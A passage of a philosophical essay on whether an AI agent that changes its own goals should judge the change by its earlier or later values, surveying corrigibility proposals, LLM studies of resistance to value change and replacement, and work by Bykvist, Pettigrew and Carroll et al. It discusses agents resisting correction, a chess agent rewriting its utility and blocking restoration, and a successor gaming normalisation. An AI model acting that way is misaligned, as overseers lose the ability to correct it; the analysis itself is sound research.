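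The learning problem disappears in this example if the agent instead has one fixed goal of satisfying whichever function is right. Learning is then worth 1, because the agent will pick the best option in either case, while picking B at once is worth 0.95. This assumes that the units of u0 and u1 are comparable. Hibbard describes a similar proposal by Daniel Dewey, in which the agent keeps a pool of possible utility functions and updates their probabilities from what it observes. The agent revises its beliefs about which function to follow while keeping the same underlying standard.

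*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives a method for constructing goals that lead an agent to accept updates, and proves that the transformation removes the agent's incentive to modify its goal or how it evaluates that goal. The argument for expecting this in trained networks is more tentative. It assumes that they are short-sighted by default and would need a training signal to acquire long-term goals. Utility indifference, an older proposal, compensates the agent for any utility it would lose through a correction. Under either proposal, the agent still judges a change by its present values, but the designers have chosen those values so that it has no reason to resist.

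### Value lock-in

Critics of the present-values standard can object that it leads to value lock-in, where present values prevent their own later revision. Under the conditions of Theorem 16, the millionth successor still acts optimally according to u0. If u0 contains a mistake, every later version will judge a repair by a standard that contains the same mistake. People seem to do better than this, since many are glad to have lost some of the values they held at fifteen and would not have wanted their younger selves to be able to prevent the change.

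One reply is that an agent may value its own reflection. Suppose the original agent adds 0.2 to the utility of any option it comes to choose by thinking carefully about its values. Adopting u1 through reflection is then worth 1.1, while picking A without reflecting is worth 1, so the agent accepts the change. It would still refuse the same change if a software bug caused it, because the change would then be worth only 0.9. Theorem 16 does not apply to this agent because Everitt and colleagues assume that utility functions ignore the record of modifications.

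The reply works only when the bonus for reflection outweighs the loss the agent expects from the change. Arriving at u2 by reflection is worth 0.2, so the agent would refuse that change however good the reasoning behind it. To accept any change reached by reflection, the agent would need a bonus above 1, which means caring more about reflection than about the difference between its best and worst outcomes. The agent's present values also determine what it counts as careful thinking.

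Another version needs no bonus. Miller and colleagues mention an agent that wants one thing if a mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false. Such an agent can settle the conjecture and act on the answer without changing its utility function. If questions about values have answers in the same sense, an agent could want from the start to act on those answers, and reflection would be a kind of discovery. It is a large assumption that questions about values have such answers, and an agent whose utility function does not refer to them would have no reason to look for them.

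### Do language models object to changes in their values?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can answer questions about hypothetical changes to their own preferences. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders and fitted a utility function to the choices. The fitted function gives each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², and the probability of choosing x over y is

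P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

To study attitudes to value change, Mazeika and colleagues took pairs of outcomes and described a future in which the model's preference between the two had reversed. They defined the severity of the reversal as the present difference in utility between the outcomes, which is also the original agent's regret if only those two outcomes are available. For the agent with u0, reversing the preference between A and B would have severity 0.1, and reversing the preference between A and C would have severity 1. Their corrigibility score is the correlation between a reversal's severity and the utility the model gave it. A lower score means that the model more consistently disfavours severe reversals.

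Scores fell as models grew larger, the direction the goal-preservation argument predicts. Mazeika and colleagues caution that this does not show that current models actively resist changes to their values. The score also measures a slope, so a model that disliked every reversal equally would not score low. Noise may also explain part of the trend, because utility functions fit smaller models' choices less well and noisy choices tend to pull a correlation towards zero.

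Such choices also may not reveal anything that motivates a model. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities in the same way for seven models, and the fitted functions predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports and to translate from Chinese, promising that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Blind judges preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable gain. A direct instruction to try hard improved the work in 25 of the 28, so the judges could detect extra effort. The outcomes concerned religions, animals, countries and policies, so preferences about value change might still influence behaviour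 more.

Other work points to similar weaknesses in the method. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) reports that preferences estimated from the actions models choose under uncertainty describe the models' behavior much better than stated preferences, which were Mazeika and colleagues' main evidence. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that forced choices stay coherent when researchers reword the questions or translate them into seven languages, but argues that a model's preferences shift with the context in which it is deployed.

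Some experiments test responses to replacement instead. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), resistance to an upgrade fell by 8.7 percentage points in an instruction-tuned model and 16.5 points in a reasoning model when the prompt called the successor a fine-tuned version of the deployed model. Calling it a competitor raised resistance by 5 points. The paper attributes this to models resisting a break in identity. That differs from protecting values, because fine-tuning can change a model's values, and a realistic agent would care about what its successor would do, regardless of the label. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) separates these possibilities by letting a model choose whether to retain its exact parameters, its accumulated context, its earlier checkpoints, its long-term objective or its preferences. Only the last two are values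 in the sense used here.

Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, let six models modify themselves by rewriting their own system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before a conversation. The prompt started empty, and each model could keep rewriting it until it decided to stop. In 54 runs, the stated core values of honesty, clarity and curiosity recurred across all six models. They lasted even through a run of 101 rewrites, although their wording kept changing. Stroganov notes that this is evidence about the prompts' content, not the models' behavior.

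Stroganov also had earlier versions judge later ones. For a sample of rewrites from runs with an instruction to improve, each model answered a test question under the old prompt and the new one. The same model, running under the old prompt, then compared the answers, which were not labeled by prompt. A verdict counted only if it stayed the same when the answers were presented in the opposite order.

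| Model | Comparisons | New prompt better | Old prompt better | No stable verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 18 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Across all five models, the earlier version preferred the change in 18 of 76 comparisons and opposed it in 16. An optimal realistic agent would never make a change that its earlier version expected to be worse. GPT-5.1 often made changes that its earlier version opposed after seeing the results, apparently because GPT-5.1 didn't notice that its longer prompts produced vaguer answers. But the judges compared the quality of answers, so the test is more about foresight than values.

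In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026), coding agents worked under assigned sets of values, such as openness or conservation, and some could rewrite those values at every iteration. On ALE-Bench, a coding benchmark, the performance differences between the sets shrank about threefold when agents could rewrite their values. These agents did worse than agents with fixed values if they started with openness, and better if they started with conservation. Realistic agents would have preserved the behaviour that their initial values favoured. But the coding agents may have treated the assigned values as advice on getting a good score, in which case rewriting them need not have changed any goal.

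## Should the change be judged by the values held after it?

The agent with u0 counts the change to u1 as a loss of 0.1, but once it has u1, it counts the same change as a gain of 1. There are several reasons to favour the later judgment.

One reason to judge the change by the later values is that the successor lives with the outcome, and by the time B arrives, nobody with u0 is left to be disappointed. This matters a good deal for people, whose lives go well or badly for them, and less for an agent whose goal concerns the outside world. A paperclip maximiser wants paperclips to exist, so its goal fails just as badly if it is no longer around to notice.

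The successor may also know more than the original. That alone doesn't favour its values, since anyone could combine the successor's better forecasts with the original's utility function. The successor's knowledge supports judging the change by its values only if it has also learned something about what is worth wanting.

Finally, the original aims may be wrong. If the designers meant to install u0's replacement, u1, from the start and installed u0 by mistake, the successor is right to reject u0, and judging by its values supports the correction that a realistic agent would resist. But judging by the later values would also support the opposite change. An agent that moves from u1 to u0 gets A instead of B, which is 0.1 better by u0, even if u1 was the right function.

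### A successor that marks its own work

Everitt and colleagues call an agent hedonistic if it wants to be satisfied at every future step by whatever utility function it has at that step. It chooses an action and its next utility function together, and scores them by

Hedonistic value = expected utility by the function just selected + γ × the hedonistic value of what follows.

In the three-option example, this agent can expect 1 whether it keeps u0 and gets A, adopts u1 and gets B, or adopts u2 and gets C, so it has no reason to prefer any of the three.

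Theorem 14 concerns a utility function u′ that always returns 1. It states that any policy that selects u′ at every step is optimal by hedonistic value, whatever else the agent does. Utilities in the model lie between 0 and 1, so no policy can score more than 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ). A policy that always selects u′ scores 1 at every step and so reaches this maximum. With γ = 0.9 the maximum is 10, while an agent that kept its old function and scored 0.6 at every step would total 6.

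The hedonistic value function ignores how a modification affects later actions, but the result doesn't depend on this lack of foresight. Everitt and colleagues note that an equivalent theorem holds for an agent that predicts its successor's actions correctly.

This is why the chess agent rewrites its utility function. Its only remaining task is then to stop anyone from restoring the old one. According to Everitt and colleagues, in the worst case it cares only about surviving to keep enjoying its score, and may be hard to stop. It might instead not care whether anyone shuts it down. They distinguish this from wireheading, in which an agent tampers with the evidence or reward it receives from outside, whereas the chess agent can still see that it is losing.

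Banning constant functions would not solve the problem. Suppose C will happen unless the agent makes an effort. The agent can adopt u2, do nothing and score 1, though by u0 this is the worst possible result. More generally, any given behaviour is optimal under some utility function, so an agent can always find later values that favour what it was going to do anyway. Because regret to the successor is never negative, a successor that chooses well from the same options will never conclude that the original would have chosen better.

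We could instead give credit for satisfying existing preferences but none for creating new ones and satisfying them. The forum post *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* calls such views preference-affecting and discusses them in relation to replacing someone's attitudes to raise their well-being. On these views, the chess agent gains nothing from its new function and still fails to win at chess. But these views count only the preferences that existed before the change, so we are back to judging the change by the earlier values.

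### Adaptive preferences

The philosopher Jon Elster discussed a human version of the problem in *Sour Grapes* (1983). In the fable, a hungry fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. A utilitarian who counts only satisfied wants would see no loss in keeping the grapes from him. But the fox thinks they are sour only because he expects to go without them, so his opinion can hardly justify keeping them from him. Elster calls preferences formed this way adaptive.

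Suppose A becomes unreachable in the three-option example. The agent's best remaining option is then B, which is worth 0.9 under u0. If the agent changes to u1, B is worth 1, although nothing in the world has improved. The change also goes further than it needs to, since u1 ranks A below even C. Colburn (2011) reports in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* that Elster thought adaptation tends to overshoot like this, and that it usually works by downgrading what the agent can't have.

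Elster contrasts adaptation with character planning, in which people knowingly shape their wants to fit their circumstances. Planners usually come to value their available options more highly. Such an agent might move to (1, 1, 0). It would then be fully content with B and value A just as highly. If A became available again, the agent would happily take it, while the agent with u1 would refuse.

Both successors score 1 when they get B, so their satisfaction doesn't distinguish the case that worried Elster from the one he approved of. He appealed to autonomy instead. Mongin (1991) explains that Elster meant autonomy to be a standard for desires between consistency, which is too weak, and ethical goodness, which is too demanding. Colburn objects that Elster never defines autonomy, except as a "mere residual" left after removing desires that irrational mechanisms have produced. But we would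 need to know what autonomy is to decide whether adaptation is one of those mechanisms.

### Transformative experience

The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if nobody can know what it is like without having it, and personally transformative if it changes what someone cares about most. Having a child may be both. Paul argues that would-be parents can't choose by expected utility because they can't assign a value in advance to what parenthood will be like for them. Even if they could, they would still have to decide whether to use their present preferences or the ones parenthood would give them.

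Asking people who have already made the change doesn't settle the matter. In Paul's best-known example, you can become a vampire, and friends who have done so say they love it, but their enthusiasm may be part of the change. Paul suggests treating such a decision as a choice about whether to discover what the new life is like, including who you would become.

A software agent may avoid half of this difficulty. If it can read u1 before adopting it, it knows exactly how its successor will rate A, B and C, but u0 still gives it no reason to care about those ratings.

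Paul's argument also complicates the case against adaptive preferences. Terlazzo (2018), in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, argues that the same adaptive preference can be objectionable from one point in a person's life and unobjectionable from another. If a transformative experience produced the preference, what the person now wants may be better for them than what they would otherwise have wanted. The fox, for example, might now be better off without the grapes, even if he came to dislike them for a bad reason.

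### Selves that disagree

A person's values at different times can conflict as sharply as u0 and u1 do. Bricker observes in *Prudence* (1980) that a person's concept of the good at one time may be radically at odds with their concept at another. Krister Bykvist asks in *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006) what it is prudent to do when our actions will shape our preferences. A companion paper, *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (2007), gives two examples. In the first, you can teach philosophy in Oxford or play the folk fiddle in Sweden, and you will come to prefer whichever life you choose. In the second, you will wish you were single if you marry and wish you were married if you don't.

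The career case has the same form as the choice between staying with u0 and adopting u1, because each self approves of its own choice and rejects the other's. If you judge by the preferences you will actually have, both options pass in the career case and both fail in the marriage case. Bykvist objects that this standard makes the better life depend on which life you lead, so you would have to predict your choice before you could evaluate it. And a rational person who already believes they will do something has nothing left to deliberate about.

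Nor is it safe to rely on agreement between the selves. Bykvist describes attitudes to whole lives with numbers, where a positive number means that the person favours the life and a negative one that they disfavour it:

| Attitudes of the person who leads | Towards life 1 | Towards life 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Life 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Life 2 | 8 | 6 |

The person prefers life 1 whichever life they lead, so it seems life 1 must be better for them. But they would be indifferent to life 1 while leading it, and would favour life 2 while leading it. If a life is good for someone exactly when they favour it while leading it, then life 2 is good for them and life 1 isn't, so life 1 can't be better.

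Relying on agreement can even produce a circular ranking. Suppose that bringing about A gives the agent u2, B gives it u0, and C gives it u1. The selves that would live with A and B both prefer A to B, those with B and C both prefer B to C, and those with C and A both prefer C to A. By this standard, A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A. Each self would also prefer a different option from the one it got.

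Bykvist proposes letting each self judge only the life it leads, and comparing the strengths of those attitudes. In the table, this means comparing the 0 with the 6 and choosing life 2. He considers it irrelevant how you would have felt about a life you never led. One might object that the person in life 2 will regret not having life 1. He replies that the 6 is an attitude to the whole life, including any regret it contains.

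Applied at every step, this standard looks much like hedonistic value, but Bykvist has an answer to the chess agent case. He suggests that favouring something could be defined as preferring it to something one is indifferent towards. The rewritten chess agent has no preferences, so it is indifferent to every outcome and has exchanged a life it might have favoured for one it doesn't care about. But the definition doesn't guard against a successor that strongly prefers whatever is easy to get. Bykvist assumes that the preferences he counts are already rational, autonomous and authentic, but a self-modifying agent's new preferences may not be.

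In *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*, Moreno (2025) criticizes a later version of the view, which applies it to different times in one life. In her main example, a young person rates an adventurous youth at 10 and a quiet old age at −5. In old age, the same person rates them at −3 and 7. Bykvist would count only the 10 and the 7. Moreno thinks this is reasonable if the negative ratings only describe how each self would feel in the other's place. For example, you may love grapes now but not mind whether you eat any at eighty, when you will dislike them. But if the young person actually wants their old age not to be quiet, Moreno sees no reason to ignore that wish just because it concerns another time.

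The utility functions in the three-option example represent wishes of this second kind. The agent with u0 wants A to happen whether or not the agent is there to see it, so Bykvist's standard would leave out a preference that the change frustrates.

### Satisfaction and endorsement

The person who leads life 2 in Bykvist's table is satisfied with it but would rather have had life 1. Someone can also endorse a change that has made them less satisfied. Suppose a man who rated his comfortable life at 5 comes to care about distant strangers. He now rates his old life at −3 and his new life at only 2, because so many of them still need help. He is less satisfied than he was, but he wouldn't go back to his old life.

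Hedonistic value measures only satisfaction, so it would count the man's change as a loss of 3. Endorsement is a better test because it requires the successor to compare the change with its absence. But a successor designed to approve of the change will endorse it, just as the fox would say that he is better off without the grapes.

### Informed and uncoerced reflection

We might therefore count the successor's verdict only if it reached its values through informed and uncoerced reflection. The chess agent would fail this test because it never considered whether lost games are as good as won ones. Unlike the bonus for reflection in the previous section, this condition applies whether or not the original agent values reflection. But it is hard to define "informed" and "uncoerced" without relying on u0.

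"Informed" is the easier term. We can ask whether the successor has accurate beliefs about the outcomes and about how it acquired its values. It is harder to say which facts the successor must consider, because relevance depends on what one cares about. We could let the original agent, or anyone else, present facts to it.

But informed selves need not agree. Bykvist considers a bachelor who learns that he wouldn't favour being married if he were. He will change his mind if he wanted marriage only on condition that he would go on wanting it, but not if he thinks marriage sacred, because an ideal isn't conditional on his continuing to hold it. Similarly, most people who want to be honest in the future want this even if they stop caring about honesty. Defining an ideal desire as one that tracks what is objectively desirable would guarantee agreement, but the desires would then contribute nothing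 to the answer.

"Uncoerced" must exclude both threats and manipulation. A threat works by making refusal worse for its target, so to recognise one we have to know what the target wanted. This uses u0 only as a fact about the agent. We can see that someone threatened what the agent valued without agreeing that it was valuable.

Colburn's account of manipulation doesn't depend on the earlier values. He holds that covert influences undermine independence, and he calls an influence covert if it could explain a person's commitment only while hidden from them. For example, single-frame advertisements during a film can make people want ice cream. They may think they simply fancy some, but if they learned about the advertisements, they would either give up the desire or find another reason for it. The fox is in the same position, because he can't go on thinking the grapes are sour if his only reason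 is that they are out of reach. Ordinary hunger arises without conscious thought, but it doesn't depend on our ignorance of its cause.

This is a better test than asking whether the successor approves of its own desires. Colburn borrows the philosopher Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman who has learned to want to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, and she disapproves of her own reluctance. Her approval and disapproval may also come from her upbringing, so we can't use them to tell which of her desires are her own.

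Mongin mentions another condition that doesn't use the earlier values. A preference for one option over a second should not reverse merely because a third becomes available, and some of Elster's cases violate this. We could add or remove options and see whether the successor's rankings of the others hold. But an agent that had permanently adopted u1 would pass this test no matter how it came to adopt it.

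Colburn's test has a gap too. He offers the absence of covert influence only as a necessary condition for independence, and the chess agent meets it because it knows exactly why it changed its function. We could exclude its rewrite by also requiring that an agent adopt new values because of something about the options themselves, not because the values are easy to satisfy. But this would also exclude character planning. A pianist who injures a hand and deliberately learns to love teaching has changed her wants because of what she can no longer do, and few people would say her new preferences don't count.

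The best reply is that reflection can start from u0 and still validly reach values that u0 ranks low. Reflection that starts from u1 will probably just confirm u1, but an agent that starts from u0 may discover a mistake or hear an argument that changes its values. This works for people, whose values are often vague or inconsistent and so give reflection something to correct. The agent with u0, however, has consistent preferences and may already know all the facts about A, B and C. It would have a reason to move to u1 only if some further consideration favoured B and an agent with u0 could recognise it.

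## Is there a standard that favours neither the earlier nor the later values?

Reflection has to start from some set of values, and starting from u0 favours the original agent. A neutral standard would have to either combine u0 and u1 or replace both.

### Adding the two utility functions

The simplest combination is the weighted sum u0 + k·u1, where k is a positive number. It scores A at 1, B at 0.9 + k and C at 0.9k. A wins if k is below 0.1, B wins if k is above 0.1, and C never wins. The number k is how many units of u0 one unit of u1 is worth. The two functions don't determine it, because we can rescale either one.

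Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, defends a weighted average of this kind for people. He had spent years deciding whether to adopt a child, knowing that parenthood might change what he valued, and Pettigrew proposes that someone in this position should choose as a collective of selves with different values. In his framework, a state s specifies both what happens and which utility function Ui the person has at each time i. The value of an option a is

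V(a) = Σ Pa(s) · [α1·U1(a, s) + α2·U2(a, s) + …], summed over all states s,

where Pa(s) is the person's present probability for s given a, and the weights α1, α2 and so on add up to 1. Only utilities need averaging. Pettigrew argues that all the selves want true beliefs, so none can complain if the present self uses its best estimate, but a self could complain if the others ignored its utilities.

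In his main example, Aneri can become a conservation officer, which she now rates at 5, or a police officer, which she now rates at 3. If she joins the police, she will come to value conformity more and rate police work at 10. Suppose her present self gets weight α, her later self gets 1 − α, and her past selves get none. Conservation is then worth 5 and police work 3α + 10(1 − α), so she should join the police if α is below 5/7. If her later rating were 5.5 instead of 10, α would have to be below 1/5.

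Pettigrew counts only the selves that exist in a given state. If the agent with u0 stays as it is, all its selves have u0 and get A, so the total is 1. If it becomes an agent with u1, the present self rates B at 0.9 and the successor rates it at 1, so the total is 1 − 0.1α, where α is the present self's weight. Staying therefore wins whenever the present self has any weight. The sum u0 + k·u1 suits an agent that will acquire u1 whatever it does and must now choose permanently between A and B. In that case, B wins unless the present self has more than 10/11 of the weight.

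Pettigrew concludes that when different options produce different selves, a common scale must fix the zero point as well as the exchange rate between units. Adding 0.2 to every value of u1, for example, doesn't change the successor's preferences, but with equal weights it raises the value of becoming the successor from 0.95 to 1.05, which makes it better than staying.

He also accepts that his rule can rank the same options differently given a more detailed description of the outcomes. His remedy is to describe the outcomes in enough detail that adding more would not change any self's utilities. An agent that rewrites its goals would therefore have to anticipate everything its successors might care about.

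### Range and variance

Economists and philosophers have proposed several ways to put different utility functions on a common scale. Range normalisation rescales each function to run from 0 to 1, as u0, u1 and u2 already do. Variance normalisation rescales each function so that its utilities have the same variance (average squared distance from their mean). Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, argue that this is the most plausible way to give every person or moral theory an equal say. Max-mean normalisation makes the gap between the highest utility and the average utility the same for every function, and *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples* compares it with range normalisation.

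Since u1 contains the same three numbers as u0 in a different order, all three methods set k to 1, and B wins. But k also depends on which options we include. Suppose we add a fourth option, D, whose value is 0 under u0 and far below all the others under u1. The table gives k and the winning option under each method.

| Options included | Range | Variance | Max-mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.10, tie | 0.10, tie | 0.10, tie |
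| A, B, C | 1.00, B | 1.00, B | 1.00, B |
| A, B, C and D, with u1(D) = −10 | 0.09, A | 0.10, B | 0.17, B |
| A, B, C and D, with u1(D) = −14 | 0.07, A | 0.08, A | 0.13, B |

(In the third row, the variance method's k is 0.103 before rounding, so B wins narrowly.) Neither agent would choose D, yet including it can change the winner from B to A. Removing C leads to a tie, because each function then has only one gap and every method makes the two gaps equal.

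This is a general problem. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post about joint work with the same three philosophers, no acceptable normalisation is independent of irrelevant alternatives or immune to lying. A normalisation is acceptable if no single function decides everything and the method never picks an option when another is better by at least one function and worse by none. The post says that the search for a principled method has, in a certain sense, failed.

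A self-modifying agent is well placed to exploit this weakness because it writes one of the functions in the sum. It could give its successor an extreme dislike of some outcome that nobody would choose, and the combined standard would then favour A.

Pettigrew rejects range normalisation for a similar reason. Under this method, a man who keeps imagining worse tortures would assign ever higher utility to a lemon ice cream, because each new worst outcome pushes everything else up the scale. Pettigrew also considers using two outcomes that both selves value equally as fixed points, but Aneri's change affects how she values every fully described outcome, because each one includes her job.

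Pettigrew's own proposal relies on comparing differences. Aneri might judge that the change in her utility for police work with chocolate ice cream equals the difference between her earlier utilities for two other outcomes. Two suitable judgements of this kind fix both the unit and the zero. They make sense only if the strength of a desire is a real quantity, and he thinks it is, because stronger desires cause more hope and more disappointment. The three-option example specifies only preferences, so nothing in it could make such a judgement about u0 and u1 true or false. A real agent might have more that could be compared, but its designers would first have to identify it.

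### People whose preferences an AI can influence

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) models an AI system that acts on behalf of a person whose preferences change, partly because of what the system does. The AI does not rewrite its own goals, so the results do not transfer directly to self-modification. But its designers face the same question of which values to use when judging a change.

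Their model is a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. It consists of:

- a set of states of the world and a set of actions;
- a set of cognitive states θ that the person might be in;
- a reward function Rθ for each cognitive state, which scores every step;
- a rule that gives the probabilities of the next state of the world and the next cognitive state, given the present ones and the action.

An ordinary decision process has one reward function, but here each cognitive state θ has its own, Rθ. A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it maximises total reward as measured by Rθ at every step, including steps at which the person is in another cognitive state. The process is normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal with respect to every cognitive state the person could reach. The three-option example is ambiguous in the same way, since only A is best by u0 and only B is best by u1.

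In Carroll and colleagues' first example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist if the AI shows them to him, and he returns to his ordinary views if it does nothing.

| Reward per step | AI shows conspiracy theories | AI does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| By Bob's ordinary views | −100 | 10 |
| By his views as a conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

Suppose Bob starts with his ordinary views and we score each step by the views he holds at the time. Over ten steps, always showing him conspiracy theories scores −100 + 9 × 100 = 800, while doing nothing scores 100. Showing him the theories already scores higher over three steps, by 100 to 30. Ten steps of the theories score −1,000 if we use his ordinary views throughout and 1,000 if we use his later views.

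In the second example, which comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but an AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will dislike the life and rate it at −10 per step. An AI that maximises reward only by his initial values will push him into poetry and keep him there, which changes his values to ones that oppose the life it has given him.

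### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that an AI could pursue in such cases. The table shows what the AI should do under each objective if Bob starts with his ordinary views.

| Objective | Values that score each step | Bob | Derek | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those held at that step | Convert | Leave alone | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
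| Final reward | Those held at the end | Convert | Motivate until the last step | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | Those held at the start | Leave alone | Motivate | Locks in early values and can cause lasting misery |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have held without the AI | Leave alone | Motivate | Gives up on improving values beyond their natural course |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those held at that step, with influence on values forbidden | Leave alone | Leave alone | Often permits little except inaction |
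| Myopic reward | Those held now, looking one step ahead | Leave alone | Motivate | Misses delayed harm and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | One function chosen as correct | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Somebody has to choose the function |
| ParetoUD | All reachable functions, each compared with inaction | Leave alone | Leave alone | Often permits only inaction |

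Carroll and colleagues conclude that every objective either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious. They suggest that existing systems are already trained in ways that resemble some of these objectives. Training recommender systems to maximise clicks over time comes closest to real-time reward, and training chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers resembles final reward.

Real-time reward can recommend something that all the selves oppose, even though it may look neutral because each self judges its own time. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the first reward function gives inaction 5 and influence 0, and the second gives them 25 and 20. Inaction scores higher under both, yet real-time reward favours influence at every step but the last, because a person scores at least 20 per step with the second function and at most 5 with the first. Subtracting 20 from the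 second function's rewards would leave its preferences unchanged and remove the incentive. The recommendation therefore depends on a zero point that neither set of preferences determines.

A defender of real-time reward might say that Bob's −100 is too small. If he really dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, his penalty should grow with the number of steps he would spend as one. Carroll and colleagues reply that the converted Bob could then raise his own numbers, and the two could keep raising them forever.

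Several of the objectives lose their appeal when an agent modifies itself. If inaction means keeping its present utility function, the natural shifts objective scores everything by u0, so it becomes the present-values standard. The constrained objective forbids any change of values. Real-time reward is close to hedonistic value and, like it, is indifferent between keeping u0 and adopting u1.

Carroll and colleagues also argue that rewards and transitions alone may not determine the right answer. In their example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge now, but she will once she is energised. Her case has the same rewards and transitions as Bob's. Many people would side with Bob's earlier views and Diana's later ones, but any rule that uses only the mathematical structure must treat the two cases alike. We could object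 that the model leaves out whatever makes the cases different. Carroll and colleagues partly accept this, but doubt that designers could collect all the relevant information in practice.

### Unanimity

The last objective in the table avoids trading one set of values against another. A policy π is unambiguously desirable if

EUθ(π) ≥ EUθ(inaction) for every reachable θ,

where EUθ is expected total reward by Rθ. ParetoUD then selects a policy from this group that no other member beats by one function without doing worse by another. The rule needs no common scale, because it only ever compares a function with itself.

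In the three-option example, if the status quo is A, the agent must keep A because every alternative is worse under u0, and if the status quo is B, it must keep B because every alternative is worse under u1. The two functions have an equal veto, but whichever of A or B came first stays permanently.

If the status quo is C, both functions rate B higher, so the agent may move to B. It could also choose a gamble that yields A with a probability of up to 0.1 and B otherwise, since u1 rates any such gamble at 0.9 or more, which is at least as high as it rates C. Requiring unanimity thus rules out most options but doesn't determine which of the remaining ones to choose.

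The result also depends on which functions have a veto. If u2 has one too, the agent can't leave C either, because C is best by u2. An agent that can write any utility function could adopt the exact reverse of u0, under which every gain by u0 is a loss. If every function it could adopt has a veto, no change that raises or lowers u0 will pass, so somebody would have to decide which functions get one.

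Somebody also has to define inaction. If an unmodified agent would bring about A, then A is the natural status quo, but if we imagine that no agent acts at all, the status quo may be C. Carroll and colleagues face the same difficulty in their clickbait example, where a recommender has to show the user something. They treat showing ordinary news as inaction and admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

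### Privileged and idealised values

We could instead judge the change by a function that belongs to neither the earlier nor the later agent. One proposal is Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, which is based on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more as they wished to be. In moral philosophy, ideal observer theorists judge things as someone fully informed, imaginative, calm and impartial would.

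Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could apply such a standard. Nobody can reach the ideal state and report back, and inferring ideal preferences from imperfect behaviour requires an accurate model of human biases, which cannot be learned from behaviour alone. They also doubt that each person has a single "true reward function".

Even if designers could apply an idealised standard, they would have to specify how to idealise the agent's values. Adding information may leave u0 unchanged. Taking account of wishes to be different might change it, but the result would then depend on whose wishes we start from. Impartiality seems closer to what we want, but an impartial observer would still need an exchange rate to weigh u0 against u1.

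In practice, the designers of a self-modifying agent would probably choose the standard. They may have good reasons to, especially if the results will affect them, but their choice would give authority to a third party's values. Assigning probabilities to rival utility functions instead would still require a common scale for comparing them.

### When the two functions describe different worlds

So far, u0 and u1 have rated the same three outcomes, but an agent may also replace the model of the world in which it defines its outcomes. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent that learned classical physics and wants to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. If it adopts a quantum model in which atoms aren't clearly defined objects, it may no longer be able to tell which states satisfy its goal.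 The old utility function must be translated into the new model before anyone can calculate regret or add utilities.

The agent could avoid the problem by valuing only its own sensory inputs, which both models predict. De Blanc rejects this because designers care about the world outside the agent, and an agent with such a goal might manipulate its inputs.

His method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. It constructs a map φ that assigns to each state of the new model a probability distribution over states of the old one. If U is the old utility function, a new state's utility is the average of U over the old states to which φ maps it:

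U′(new state) = Σ φ(old state | new state) · U(old state).

A second map goes from the old model to the new. Together, the maps should let each model imitate the other. If we translate a state from one model into the other, predict the effect of an action there and translate the result back, the result should be close to what the first model predicts directly. The models should also predict similar observations. De Blanc measures the errors by KL divergence and chooses the pair of maps with the smallest total error across both directions.

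He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. The best result from ten runs of a simple search maps each end to the corresponding end, and maps the new middle position to the two old interior positions with a probability of about one half each. The translated function gives the right-hand end a utility of 1 and every other position 0, as most people would expect.

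If the agent had wanted the third of the four positions instead, the same map would give a utility of 1 to the fourth of the five positions and about 0.5 to the middle one. This result is less obviously right, because the agent might have cared about being three positions from the left.

The method treats the two models alike, but all the utilities come from the old one. It extends u0 to a new description of the world and doesn't weigh u0 against a successor's values. It also uses only the structure of the models, so it can't distinguish two states that lead to the same observations and respond in the same way to every action, even if the agent valued one and not the other. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models.

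### Neutral in form only

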